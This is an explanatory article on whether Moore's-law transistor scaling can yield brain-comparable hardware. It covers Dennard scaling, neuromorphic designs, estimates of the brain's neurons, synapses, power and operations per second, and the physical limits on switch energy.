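# Whether Moore's-law scaling can produce hardware comparable to the brain

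## Moore's law, the brain as a yardstick, and the argument in outline

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a digital computer consists mostly of transistors turning one another on and off. For decades manufacturers kept the doubling going largely by making transistors smaller, which also made them faster and let them use less power. The human brain is the usual benchmark for where this might lead. Scientific American's 2013 feature *Neuroelectronics Make Smarter Computer Chips* described the brain as smaller than a shoebox and using less power than a household light bulb.

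Whether shrinking transistors further can produce hardware comparable to the brain depends partly on physics, because very small devices are noisy, sending signals along wires takes energy, and heat has to be removed. It also depends on design. Some engineers think that digital computers waste most of what a transistor can do, and that a more brain-like design would come much closer to the brain with the same silicon.

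### How a transistor switches

The standard transistor is the MOSFET (metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor). Two regions of silicon, the source and the drain, contain many mobile electrons. A short channel connects them, and an electrode called the gate sits over the channel, separated from it by a very thin insulator. At a low gate voltage, the channel is an energy barrier that keeps electrons in the source. A higher gate voltage lowers the barrier and lets current flow.

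The switch never turns off completely. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, typically about kT (4.1 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature), and a few always have enough to cross the barrier. Their number falls exponentially with the barrier's height. Raising the gate voltage lowers the barrier, so the current grows exponentially, at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts at room temperature. Above the threshold voltage, the charge already in the channel weakens the gate's effect on the barrier, and the current grows more slowly.

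A logic circuit represents a 1 by charging a wire and the gates attached to it to the supply voltage, and a 0 by draining them. The switching energy, which is the energy used to change the signal, is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance of the wire and gates and V is the voltage. Smaller parts reduce this energy because they have less capacitance. Lowering the voltage has a larger effect because V is squared.

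### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He had drawn a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The line reached 65,000 components in 1975. The forecast was as much economic as technical, since each point represented the chip size at which the cost per component was lowest. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to two years, the figure given in Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law.

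Even in 1975, shrinking components explained only part of the growth in chip complexity. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) noted that lines on a chip had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, a 25-fold gain in density. Annual doubling since 1959, however, implied a 65,000-fold gain in complexity.

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) at IBM explained why shrinking transistors brought such large gains. If engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltages by some factor κ, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that give the silicon its electrical properties, the electric fields inside stay the same, so the device works as before. Capacitance and delay each fall by a factor of κ, and the switching energy falls by a factor of κ³. The group compared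 transistors with gate insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick (κ = 5), and the measured curves matched once they rescaled the axes.

When κ = 1.4, roughly one generation of chips, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each can switch 1.4 times as often, and each switch uses about 35% as much energy. The product of these three numbers is about 1, so the power per unit area does not change. This is called Dennard scaling, and it means that a chip can have more transistors running faster without producing more heat per square millimetre.

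Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage, and the 1974 paper already contained the reason this would stop. The exponential part of a transistor's behaviour does not scale, because the thermal energy, kT, depends on temperature, not size. To run on a lower supply voltage, a transistor needs a lower threshold voltage, and each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold lets up to ten times as much current leak through when the transistor is supposed to be off. The Shape of Code blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives the two limits that designers hit: supply voltages of about 1 volt, and gate insulators less than seven atoms thick, which leaked current. It dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when processor clock speeds stopped rising, though other accounts put it a year or two earlier.

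With the voltage fixed, the same 1.4-fold shrink only cuts the switching energy to about 70% of its previous value. If the clock still sped up, power per unit area would double with each generation. Moore's law continued, but each doubling now brought a heat problem.

Dennard and colleagues also identified a problem with wires. A wire that shrinks in every direction gains resistance as fast as it loses capacitance, so its response time stays the same while the transistors around it get faster.

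### Why a 2 nm process has no 2 nm gate

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length that is now only a few atoms across, though the transistors themselves are larger. *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 IEEE Spectrum article by the journalist Samuel Moore, traces how the names stopped matching real dimensions. Until the mid-1990s, the number was the length of the gate or half the distance from one metal wire to the next, which were about equal. Each generation made both 30% smaller, which doubled density because 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half.

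The dimensions then stopped shrinking at the same rate. Gates in the "130 nm" process were 70 nm long, because manufacturers shrank them faster than everything else to gain speed. Later the gates nearly stopped shrinking, because when the source and drain are too close together, the drain's electric field lowers the barrier that the gate is supposed to control, and the transistor leaks current. Intel's "22 nm" process of 2011 had 26 nm gates. It used a new shape of transistor, the FinFET, in which the channel is an upright fin with the gate wrapped around it. The fins were 8 nm wide.

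Density kept rising through tighter spacing and better layouts, and the nanometre labels on new processes kept shrinking by 30% with each generation, for example from 3 nm to roughly 2 nm. The industry's 2021 roadmap projected that a "2.1 nm" process would have neighbouring gates 45 nm apart and its closest wires 20 nm apart. The same label can also mean different dimensions at different companies. WikiChip rates Intel's 10 nm process as comparable to other manufacturers' 7 nm. Any argument about transistors a few atoms wide therefore has to use measured dimensions. A nanometre is about five silicon atoms, so an 8 nm fin is about 40 atoms wide.

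### Four ways of being comparable

"Comparable to the brain" can mean several things. Four yardsticks cover most of them.

- **Operations per second.** For the brain the natural unit is the synaptic event, the arrival of one spike (a neuron's brief electrical pulse) at one synapse (the junction between two neurons). For a digital machine it is usually a multiplication or an addition. Setting one equal to the other is a convention.
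- **Stored connections.** The number of synapses, or of separately adjustable weights in an artificial network.
- **Energy per operation.** The power of the whole machine, memory and wires included, divided by its operations per second.
- **Communication within a given volume.** How much traffic the units can exchange when the machine has to fit in a certain space and get rid of its heat.

A machine can do well on one measure and very badly on another. In 2013, BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, emulated 400,000 neurons at up to 10,000 times biological speed, according to Scientific American. The brain has about 86 billion neurons. Assuming the artificial neurons had as many synapses as real ones, BrainScaleS at top speed came within a factor of about 20 of the brain in operations per second, but fell short by a factor of more than 200,000 in stored connections. Running faster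 does not reduce the storage gap, because the machine must still store a value for each connection.

Neurogrid, a Stanford machine with a million neurons, shows how judgments of energy efficiency depend on the comparison. It used about 100,000 times less energy than a personal computer simulating the same number of neurons, according to Abate's 2014 university report, *Stanford scientists create circuit board modeled on the human brain*. But the brain has 80,000 times as many neurons as Neurogrid and uses only three times the power, so Neurogrid used about 27,000 times as much power per neuron. Its connections are also awkward to count, because each neuron had about 5,000 on average but nobody could adjust them individually, so the machine had billions of connections without storing billions of values.

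Artificial networks on conventional chips also have far fewer connections than the brain. *Smart sensors using artificial intelligence for on-detector electronics and ASICs* (2022) put the number of synapses in the brain at more than 1,000 times the number of weights in the largest transformer, the type of network behind current language models. That ratio is several years old and changes with the size of the models. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) noted that the largest brain-inspired machines could fill several cubic metres and lost much of their efficiency in the connections between chips.

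### Boahen's argument

Kwabena Boahen, the Stanford engineer who led the Neurogrid project, thinks that shrinking transistors will undermine digital computing. He argued for an alternative in *A Neuromorph's Prospectus* (2017) and summarized the argument in a few sentences in *Neuromorphic Chips* (2017), a talk he gave the same spring.

The argument starts from the width of a transistor's channel. Electrons cross a wide channel side by side. Defects in or near the insulator can trap an electron and later release it, and while the electron is trapped, its charge repels others passing nearby. In a wide channel this blocks only a small part of the path, so the current dips a little. As the channel narrows, the blocked share grows, and once electrons can cross only in single file, one trapped electron can shut off the current altogether.

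Digital logic tolerates faulty transistors poorly, because each gate has to produce the right bit every time. Stanford News' *As Moore's law nears its physical limits*, an account of the 2017 paper, reports that about 4% of the smallest transistors could be expected to fail. A two-input NAND, a common logic gate, has four transistors. If failures are independent, about 15% of these gates would contain at least one bad transistor, and a processor has many millions of gates.

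Nerve cells, however, run on parts that behave this way. Current crosses a cell's membrane through ion channels, protein pores that Boahen describes as "single-lane nanoscale devices that are intermittently blocked". Boahen conjectures that the brain tolerates these blockages by dividing the work between analog and digital parts of the neuron. A neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive signals, do analog computing by adding up many small currents, so the loss of one changes the total only slightly. Its axon, the fibre that carries signals away, is digital in the sense that a spike is either there or not, so a spike can travel a long way without accumulating the small errors that would spoil an analog signal.

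The proposal is to build chips like this, with analog circuits for the dendrites and digital circuits for the axons. The Stanford News account lists hierarchical organisation, distributed computation and feedback loops as further parts of the plan. In an interview with The Next Platform in the same year, Boahen criticised other brain-inspired chips for borrowing their communication networks from supercomputers. Those networks carry a message from one point to one other point, whereas an axon branches and reaches many targets at once. (Boahen has since gone further, with a nanoscale transistor that emulates a dendrite.)

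The 2017 ambitions were fairly modest. Boahen had the technology in mind for jobs with very tight energy limits, such as neural implants and drones' onboard computers. He told Stanford News that it was "complementary" and would not replace current computers.

### Where the idea came from

Boahen trained under Carver Mead, a chip designer at the California Institute of Technology who coined the word "neuromorphic" for hardware that copies features of the nervous system. Mead's group spent the 1980s building such circuits. *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, which Mead published in 1990, was the field's founding statement.

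Mead began with the energy used per operation. A microprocessor of the time did about 10 million operations a second on 1 watt, or 10^-7 joules per operation. Mead roughly estimated that the brain uses a billionth as much, counting each pulse at each synapse as an operation. Even the best digital technology Mead could foresee would need 10 megawatts to match one brain.

A digital operation took about a million times more energy than switching a single transistor. Mead attributed a factor of 100 to wires, which have far more capacitance than the gates they drive, and the other factor of 10,000 to the number of transistors that switch to carry out one operation. Three decades later, in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) gave the same explanation for the hardware of 2010 but put the loss from moving data higher, at a factor of more than 1,000. He put the added energy for signals that leave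 the chip at another factor of at least 1,000.

Mead proposed to address the wires by keeping data local, which digital designers can also do, and the factor of 10,000 by using analog computing. The current through a transistor below its threshold, which digital designers see only as leakage, depends exponentially on voltage, much as the current through a nerve membrane does. Two currents that flow into the same wire add up without an adding circuit, and a capacitor sums a current over time. Mead wanted to compute directly with these effects.

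The main demonstration was a silicon retina by Mead's student Misha Mahowald. Each light sensor fed a grid of resistors that averaged the light over its neighbourhood, and the output was the difference between the sensor's reading and the average, which brings out edges. By Mead's reckoning, this and similar chips used about 10,000 times less energy per operation than a digital design in the same technology, and about 100,000 times more than the brain. The chips also had a serious flaw, because no two transistors are exactly alike. Under perfectly even light, the retina produced a random pattern. Mead's group fixed this by letting the circuit adjust itself, using ultraviolet light to move charge on and off insulated gates until the outputs evened out. Mead considered this self-correction part of the method, since brains also have to cope with mismatched parts.

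Mead and Boahen differ on one point. Mead considered whether nerves are efficient because they work with single molecules, and rejected the idea because a membrane uses large populations of channels, much as a transistor uses a population of electrons. If he is right, the brain survives the blocking of any one channel because many others do the same job. A chip could copy this by using many unreliable transistors for each task, but it would then need space and power for all of them.

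### Three separate claims

The argument that came out of this history combines claims about noise, wiring and the remedy, and one can accept any of them while doubting the others.

The noise claim is that transistors become too unreliable for digital logic as they shrink. The relevant evidence includes physical theory, such as the Landauer limit (the least heat that erasing a bit must produce), and measurements on very small transistors and on single-electron devices, which pass electrons one at a time. Showing that small devices are noisy would not be enough to establish the claim, because digital designers can correct errors. Some researchers were already pursuing statistical error correction in 2013. The claim therefore also depends on how much overhead correction adds, and on whether manufacturers ever sell transistors with a single lane.

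The wiring claim is that moving signals takes more resources than processing them, and that shrinking components does little to change this. Perfectly reliable transistors would not help either. The evidence is the capacitance of wires, the geometry of packing units together, and the rate at which heat can escape. Mead argued on theoretical grounds that a network can grow without becoming mostly wire only if the number of connections falls at least as fast as the inverse square of their length.

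The claim that the proposed remedy, analog computing with digital communication, outperforms digital design does not depend on the claim about noise. Mead argued for it in 1990 using transistors about a micrometre in size, which were wide enough for many electrons to pass side by side. Only a comparison of working machines can settle it, on the same task, to the same accuracy, and with all their memory and wiring included. Boahen's comparison with TrueNorth, IBM's all-digital brain-inspired chip, does not meet that standard, because the 20-fold advantage is for an unbuilt version of Neurogrid that would use TrueNorth's more modern transistors. Others in the field had already chosen digital hardware, including Steve Furber's group at the University of Manchester, which built its SpiNNaker machine from low-power digital processors. These use more energy than Neurogrid's analog circuits but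 behave more predictably and are much easier to program.

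## Measurements of the brain: how much hardware there is to match

Comparisons between machines and the brain are only as precise as the measurements of the brain. The brain's power consumption and number of neurons are known to within a factor of about two. The number of synapses and the average firing rate are much less certain, and estimates of the brain's operations per second and energy per operation depend on both.

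### Neurons

For decades, the standard estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain was 100 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, could find no study supporting it. Earlier estimates ranged from 3 billion to 1 trillion, and researchers settled on 100 billion around 1991.

The usual figure, 86 billion neurons, comes from a 2009 study by Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group. Neurons are much denser in some parts of the brain than in others, which makes it hard to estimate the total from a few patches counted under a microscope. The group instead broke the tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, mixed it until uniform, and counted the nuclei in small samples. A stain for NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, showed what share of the nuclei came from neurons. The same method overturned the belief that glia, the brain's other main type of cell,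 outnumber neurons ten to one. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) puts the ratio of glia to neurons below one to one.

The 2009 study covered four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. Goriely calculated that with so small a sample, the true average could lie anywhere between 73 and 99 billion neurons. A second group, led by Roberto Lent, used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84. It found an average of 67 billion, and the true average could range from 61 to 73 billion. The women were older and their brains were lighter, but Goriely did not think either fact clearly explained the gap. Among the women, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons. Lent still defended the higher figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

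The location of the neurons affects hardware estimates more than this dispute does. Only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review that also lists three studies with averages from 10 to 21 billion. Most of the rest are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each, so multiplying all 86 billion neurons by the number of synapses on a typical cortical neuron overestimates the brain's total number of synapses.

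### Synapses

Synapses are too small to count with an ordinary microscope, and there are too many to count one by one, so researchers estimate the total from samples. In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), Tang and colleagues estimated the volume of the neocortex (nearly all of the cerebral cortex) in five young men's brains, measured the density of synapses in small samples with an electron microscope, and multiplied the two. The average was 164 trillion synapses, and the brains typically differed from it by 17%. Because the tissue came from autopsies, the group also checked whether synapses disappear after death. In five large animals, the density was 3.9% lower when preservation was delayed by two days, but the difference was not statistically significant.

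Other measurements of density disagree with this one. For *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues cut a cubic millimetre of cortex into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick. A surgeon had removed the tissue from a woman with epilepsy to reach a problem underneath. Software found 150 million synapses. Checking some of the axons by hand showed that the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones, and had counted some that did not exist. The corrected total was 153 million.

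*Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, a study of another part of the temporal lobe, found 410 million synapses per cubic millimetre. It also cites a measurement of 490 million from one layer of the region that Shapson-Coe and colleagues sampled, about three times their figure. Part of that gap may arise because their sample was a slab through all six layers. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, took a still higher density, 700 million, from older anatomical work.

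Lennie puts the volume of the neocortex at 475 cubic centimetres, so these densities imply totals from about 70 trillion to 330 trillion synapses, a range that includes Tang's total. For the whole brain, AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* suggests about 10^14 (100 trillion) and notes that a popular range of 10^14 to 10^15 appears without a source. The upper figure equals 100 billion neurons times 10,000 synapses each. That many synapses per neuron is about right for the cortex but not for the cerebellum.

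### Power and firing rates

The 20-watt figure measures the energy released by the glucose the brain burns. Lennie cites a median consumption of 77 milligrams a minute for a young adult's brain, which releases 20 watts. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) gives a lower figure of 12 watts, and Boahen has used 10. In National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb* (2006), Bill Leonard, an expert on human brain evolution, considered Boahen's figure slightly low and estimated about 15 watts for an average-sized brain.

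Firing rates are harder to establish. Electrodes can record from only a small share of neurons at once, and experimenters find active neurons more easily than silent ones. A monkey's cortical neuron can fire up to 100 times a second while the animal performs a task, but that rate is a poor guide to the average. Lennie therefore estimated the average from the energy supply.

Cells use glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their activity. Lennie calculated that the neocortex makes about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute and uses about half of them to pump sodium and potassium ions back across cell membranes. Of that half, 1.3 × 10^21 go to keeping neurons and glia at their resting voltages, which leaves about 0.4 × 10^21 for spikes. Each spike requires about 2.2 billion ATP molecules for pumping, so the 19 billion cortical neurons can average 0.16 spikes per second each,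 or about one every six seconds.

The energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers, so the estimated spike rate is sensitive to both. If the pumps used 60% of the ATP instead of 50%, the rate would nearly double, though Lennie judged that no single input could change the result much. When Lennie set five inputs to rather extreme values, all favouring more spikes, the average rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second.

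Even so, energy limits how often cortical neurons can fire. By Lennie's best estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, only one cortical neuron in 312 can send one at any moment. A digital chip that did the arithmetic for every connection at every time step would therefore do a lot of work that the brain avoids.

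### Computation and communication

In Lennie's energy budget, nearly half of the cortex's energy goes to tasks unrelated to signalling, such as moving materials around the cell. Maintaining resting voltages takes another 38%, and pumping ions after spikes takes 13%. About half the energy used by a spike goes to the currents it causes in the neurons that receive it, and a third goes to sending it along the axon. Scientific American reported later work that attributed only 15% of this energy to the spikes themselves and 85% to synaptic transmission, because real spikes waste less energy than earlier budgets assumed.

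Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, separated the power used for computation from the power used for communication. They defined computation as what a neuron does with its inputs. Communication includes sending spikes and releasing transmitter, the chemical that carries a signal across a synapse. Their preprint estimated that computation in the cortex uses 0.2 watts and long-distance communication more than 20 times as much. In the version published in 2021, the figures were 0.1 and 3.5 watts, a ratio of 35.

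*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives a similar ratio for the cortex's grey matter, the tissue that contains its cell bodies and most of its synapses. Drawing on Vijay Balasubramanian's 2021 review of the brain's power use, it puts the grey matter's total at about 3 watts, with 1.67 going to communication, 0.05 to computation, and most of the rest to modifying synapses. It also quotes 2 nanowatts per neuron, but 3 watts divided among 16 billion neurons is only about 0.2 nanowatts each.

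The ratio of 35 depends on the model. In Lennie's budget, the currents in receiving neurons use about 7% of the cortex's energy. The ratio is only about 5 even if all the other energy that neurons use for signalling, including to maintain their resting voltages, counts as communication. Communication still uses the larger share of energy in both budgets.

### From synaptic events to operations per second

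*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to convert such measurements into computing power. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He expressed his estimates in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation.

The main method starts by counting synaptic events. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the brain has 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. The simplest model treats an event as adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's total, which takes one operation. Carlsmith allowed for up to 100 operations per event, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

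Many neuroscientists would object that one operation is too few. A synapse's strength changes with its recent activity, and a dendrite can do more than add up its inputs. When enough inputs arrive close together on one branch, channels in the membrane can amplify them, so the effect of one input depends on its neighbours. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers to do it well. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulation, a single hidden layer was enough. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) proposes giving artificial networks such active dendrites to reduce the energy they use for communication, since a neuron that computes more within its own branches may need to send fewer messages.

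These results do not show that a computer must perform all that arithmetic. A detailed simulation of a transistor also takes many operations, although the transistor may only be switching one bit. Carlsmith thought the arguments for lower numbers were stronger than those for higher ones.

Computers can already do roughly the same job as some parts of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex. A second method is to scale up the computing power needed for one of those parts to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and the retina may not be typical of the brain.

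Another approach sets an upper bound using the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP's worth of the brain's work involves erasing at least one bit, the brain does at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found this conclusion plausible but did not consider the argument conclusive. He discussed a method based on the brain's communication bandwidth only briefly.

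Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These are personal probabilities, and Carlsmith warned that the choice of experts may have favoured low estimates. Both probabilities are for a machine that is not limited by memory or data transfer.

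That assumption leaves out much of the difficulty. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, is rated at almost 4 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations per second, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 1,250 H100s. According to Carlsmith, Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, said that storing the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

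### Energy per synaptic event

Dividing the brain's power by its rate of synaptic events gives an energy per event, which engineers can compare with a chip's energy per operation. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, assumed 10^15 synapses, 0.7 spikes per second and 20 watts, which gives 29 femtojoules (29 × 10^-15 joules) per event. They concluded that the H100 chip was only about 8 times less efficient than the brain. However, they used 253 femtojoules per operation for the chip, while dividing its 700 watts by its rated speed gives 177, so the ratio on their assumptions is closer to 6.

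If the brain has 10^14 synapses, however, each event takes 290 femtojoules, and the chip is 1.6 times more efficient than the brain. The difference comes entirely from the estimated number of synapses. Other published inputs widen the range of results further.

| Inputs | Events per second | Energy per event |
|---|---|---|
| Boahen's 2006 figures: 10^16 events per second, 10 watts | 10^16 | 1 fJ |
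| 10^15 synapses, 0.7 spikes per second, 20 watts | 7 × 10^14 | 29 fJ |
| Lennie's figures for the neocortex alone: 3.3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.16 spikes per second, 9 watts | 5 × 10^13 | about 165 fJ |
| 10^14 synapses, 0.7 spikes per second, 20 watts | 7 × 10^13 | 290 fJ |
| 10^14 synapses, 0.16 spikes per second, 20 watts | 1.6 × 10^13 | 1,250 fJ |

The chip's figure is also debatable because its rated speed depends on skipping multiplications by zero. Without that shortcut, an operation uses about 350 femtojoules, which puts the brain slightly ahead again in the fourth row. If a synaptic event counts as 10 operations, the brain is ahead in every row.

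The figures in the table include the energy that keeps the brain alive and ready to signal. In Lennie's budget, only about an eighth of the energy depends on spikes, so each additional synaptic event uses roughly 20 femtojoules. This smaller figure better measures the efficiency of a synapse as a device. The table's figures are fairer for comparing whole machines, since a chip's power also includes what its idle circuits use.

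### Computing with unreliable parts

Neurons have unreliable synapses as well as the noisy ion channels in Boahen's argument. A spike that reaches a synapse often releases no transmitter. Lennie assumed, based on recordings from rat cortex, that this happens half the time.

A dendrite can reduce this noise by adding up its inputs. Suppose 1,000 spikes reach a neuron and each has an independent 50% chance of getting through. On average 500 do, with a standard deviation of the square root of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 16, which is an error of about 3%. With 100 spikes, the error would be 10%. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs, and adding inputs does not help with failures that happen together.

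Some connections between neurons are also redundant. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that most connections were weak, but in rare cases one axon made as many as 50 synapses on the same neuron. If each of those synapses independently failed half the time, the chance of all 50 failing at once would be less than one in 10^15.

A threshold keeps errors from building up along the axon. When the voltage at one point rises far enough, ion channels there open and drive it to the full height of a spike, which sets off the next stretch of membrane. Disturbances too small to reach the threshold die away.

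Synaptic failures may even be useful. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (2021) describes a simulated network that learned to recognise objects in images while its synapses failed at random. The network could adjust how often each synapse failed. It came to spend most of its energy on a few important synapses, and it transmitted more useful information per unit of energy. The simulation used the average strength of the synapses as a proxy for energy.

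Human synapses may also be more reliable than rat synapses. The 2025 review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes human synapses with large release sites and large stores of transmitter, consistent with high reliability. If human synapses never failed, each spike would use more energy, and Lennie's estimate of the average firing rate would fall from 0.16 to about 0.1 spikes per second.

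### Which details matter

Better counts would narrow these ranges but would not settle how much of the brain's machinery a computer has to reproduce. Neurons also influence one another through diffusing chemicals, direct electrical junctions and weak electric fields, and glia may take part in processing. Researchers can find these mechanisms and measure the energy they use without learning whether intelligence depends on them.

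Even perfect measurements of the brain might not be enough to show how it processes information. In a 2017 study that Carlsmith describes, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter any part of it. With these methods they found patterns in the data but could not work out how the processor handled information.

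Experts therefore start from different assumptions. Some begin with a simple model that has had some success and want evidence that it needs more detail, while others begin with the full biological complexity and want evidence that any of it can be left out. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that a successful simulation of a simple animal would help by putting a limit on the detail required. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of Carlsmith's 2020 report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

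## Theory of noise: how little energy a digital switch can use

The brain uses between 1 and 1,250 femtojoules per synaptic event, depending on which measurements one accepts. A digital chip needs many switches for one arithmetic operation, so its chances of matching the brain depend partly on how little energy each switch can use. This energy has a physical minimum because heat makes electrons move randomly, and a switch has to hold its state despite that motion.

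### The two-well switch

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, derived the minimum switching energy from a simple model. One electron sits in one of two wells, regions where its energy is low, separated by an energy barrier. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. In a transistor, the source and drain are the wells and the channel is the barrier.

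The chance that heat carries the electron over a barrier of height E is exp(−E/kT). If that chance reaches one half, the electron's position no longer gives any information about the bit. This happens at E = kT ln 2, about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, so the barrier has to be higher than this.

An electron can also tunnel, which means passing through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. This happens more often when the barrier is thin. Zhirnov and colleagues estimated the thinnest usable barrier from Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, by which the uncertainties in a particle's position and momentum, multiplied together, come to at least roughly ħ (Planck's constant divided by 2π). An electron of mass m and energy E has momentum √(2mE), so the smallest size is

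x = ħ / √(2mE) ≈ 1.5 nanometres.

The matching relation between energy and time gives the shortest switching time:

t = ħ / E ≈ 0.04 picoseconds.

The gate in IBM's "2 nm" transistor of 2021 is 12 nanometres long, only eight times the size limit.

Lent, Liu and Lu (2006), in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata*, rejected the 1.5-nanometre figure. They objected that the formula for momentum uses kinetic energy, whereas the energy in the model is the height of a barrier, which need not equal the kinetic energy. They argued that a designer who halves the distance between the wells can quadruple the barrier and get the same behaviour. The limit would then be the size of atoms, since nobody can build a barrier out of anything smaller. They pointed to molecules that chemists had already made, in which the charge moves only 0.6 nanometres. Zhirnov and Cavin (2007), in *Comment on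 'Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata'*, defended the estimate, arguing that the electron's kinetic energy must be lower than the barrier.

This disagreement matters less than it seems, because the 2003 paper also allowed for smaller switches if the barrier is higher than kT ln 2, though these would produce more heat.

### Heat from a fully packed chip

A square centimetre can hold 4.7 × 10^13 switches if each is a square 1.5 nanometres across. If each one switches every 0.04 picoseconds and turns kT ln 2 into heat each time, the chip produces 3.7 megawatts per square centimetre. Zhirnov and colleagues put the figure at 5 to 10 megawatts, because switches this small need a higher energy barrier to counter tunnelling. By comparison, the surface of the sun emits about 6,000 watts per square centimetre.

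The heat produced per unit area grows as the cube of the barrier height, E. The number of switches that fit in a given area and their switching speed are both proportional to E, and each switching event releases energy E as heat.

Cooling methods fall short by a factor of at least several thousand. An experiment with water in tiny channels cut into the silicon removed 790 watts per square centimetre, and one estimate put the ultimate limit for this kind of cooling at about 1,000. Working chips have hot spots, so Zhirnov and colleagues considered several hundred watts the practical limit for a flat chip. Stacking chips adds switches faster than it adds surface for cooling. Limited to 300 watts, a fully packed chip of minimum-energy switches could run at about 2 GHz, roughly 1/12,000 of its top speed. Once a chip reaches its cooling limit, designers can add switches only by running them more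 slowly.

Refrigerating a switch does not reduce the minimum total energy it needs. If a device at temperature T gives off heat Q, running it and pumping that heat into a room at 300 kelvin takes at least Q × 300/T in total. At 30 kelvin, kT ln 2 is ten times smaller than at room temperature, but each joule of heat requires at least ten joules in total, which cancels the saving. The energy needed to prevent tunnelling does not fall with temperature, so cooling to 30 kelvin multiplies the total energy required for that by at least ten.

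Zhirnov and colleagues also doubted that parallel computing would avoid the problem, since engineers usually run parallel units as fast as they can. The brain, by contrast, has a great many neurons, each of which is idle most of the time.

### The energy needed for reliability

A switch with a barrier of kT ln 2 is useless, because it loses its bit half the time. To see what a working chip needs, take one with 10^11 switches running at 1 GHz, and suppose that each switch has one chance to fail per clock cycle. IBM announced a technology that puts nearly that many transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, as Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reported in June. A year has 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, which makes 3.2 × 10^27 chances of an error. For one error a year,

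exp(−E/kT) = 1 / (3.2 × 10^27), so E = kT × ln(3.2 × 10^27) ≈ 63 kT.

That is 0.26 attojoules (0.26 × 10^-18 joules), about 90 times kT ln 2.

Because E depends on the logarithm of the error rate, making the chip more reliable takes little extra energy. Going from one error a year to one every thousand years takes only 7 kT more. For the same reason, saving energy near the limit is dangerous. With half the barrier, the chip would make about 1.8 million errors a second.

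The assumption of one chance per cycle is generous. If the electron had a chance to cross the barrier every 0.04 picoseconds, it would have about 27,000 chances per cycle, and the barrier would have to be 10 kT higher. Tunnelling has to be equally rare. By the standard formula for a rectangular barrier, a barrier 63 kT high must be nearly 5 nanometres thick to achieve this. About 4 × 10^12 such switches fit on a square centimetre, and with 300 watts of cooling they could all switch at roughly 270 MHz.

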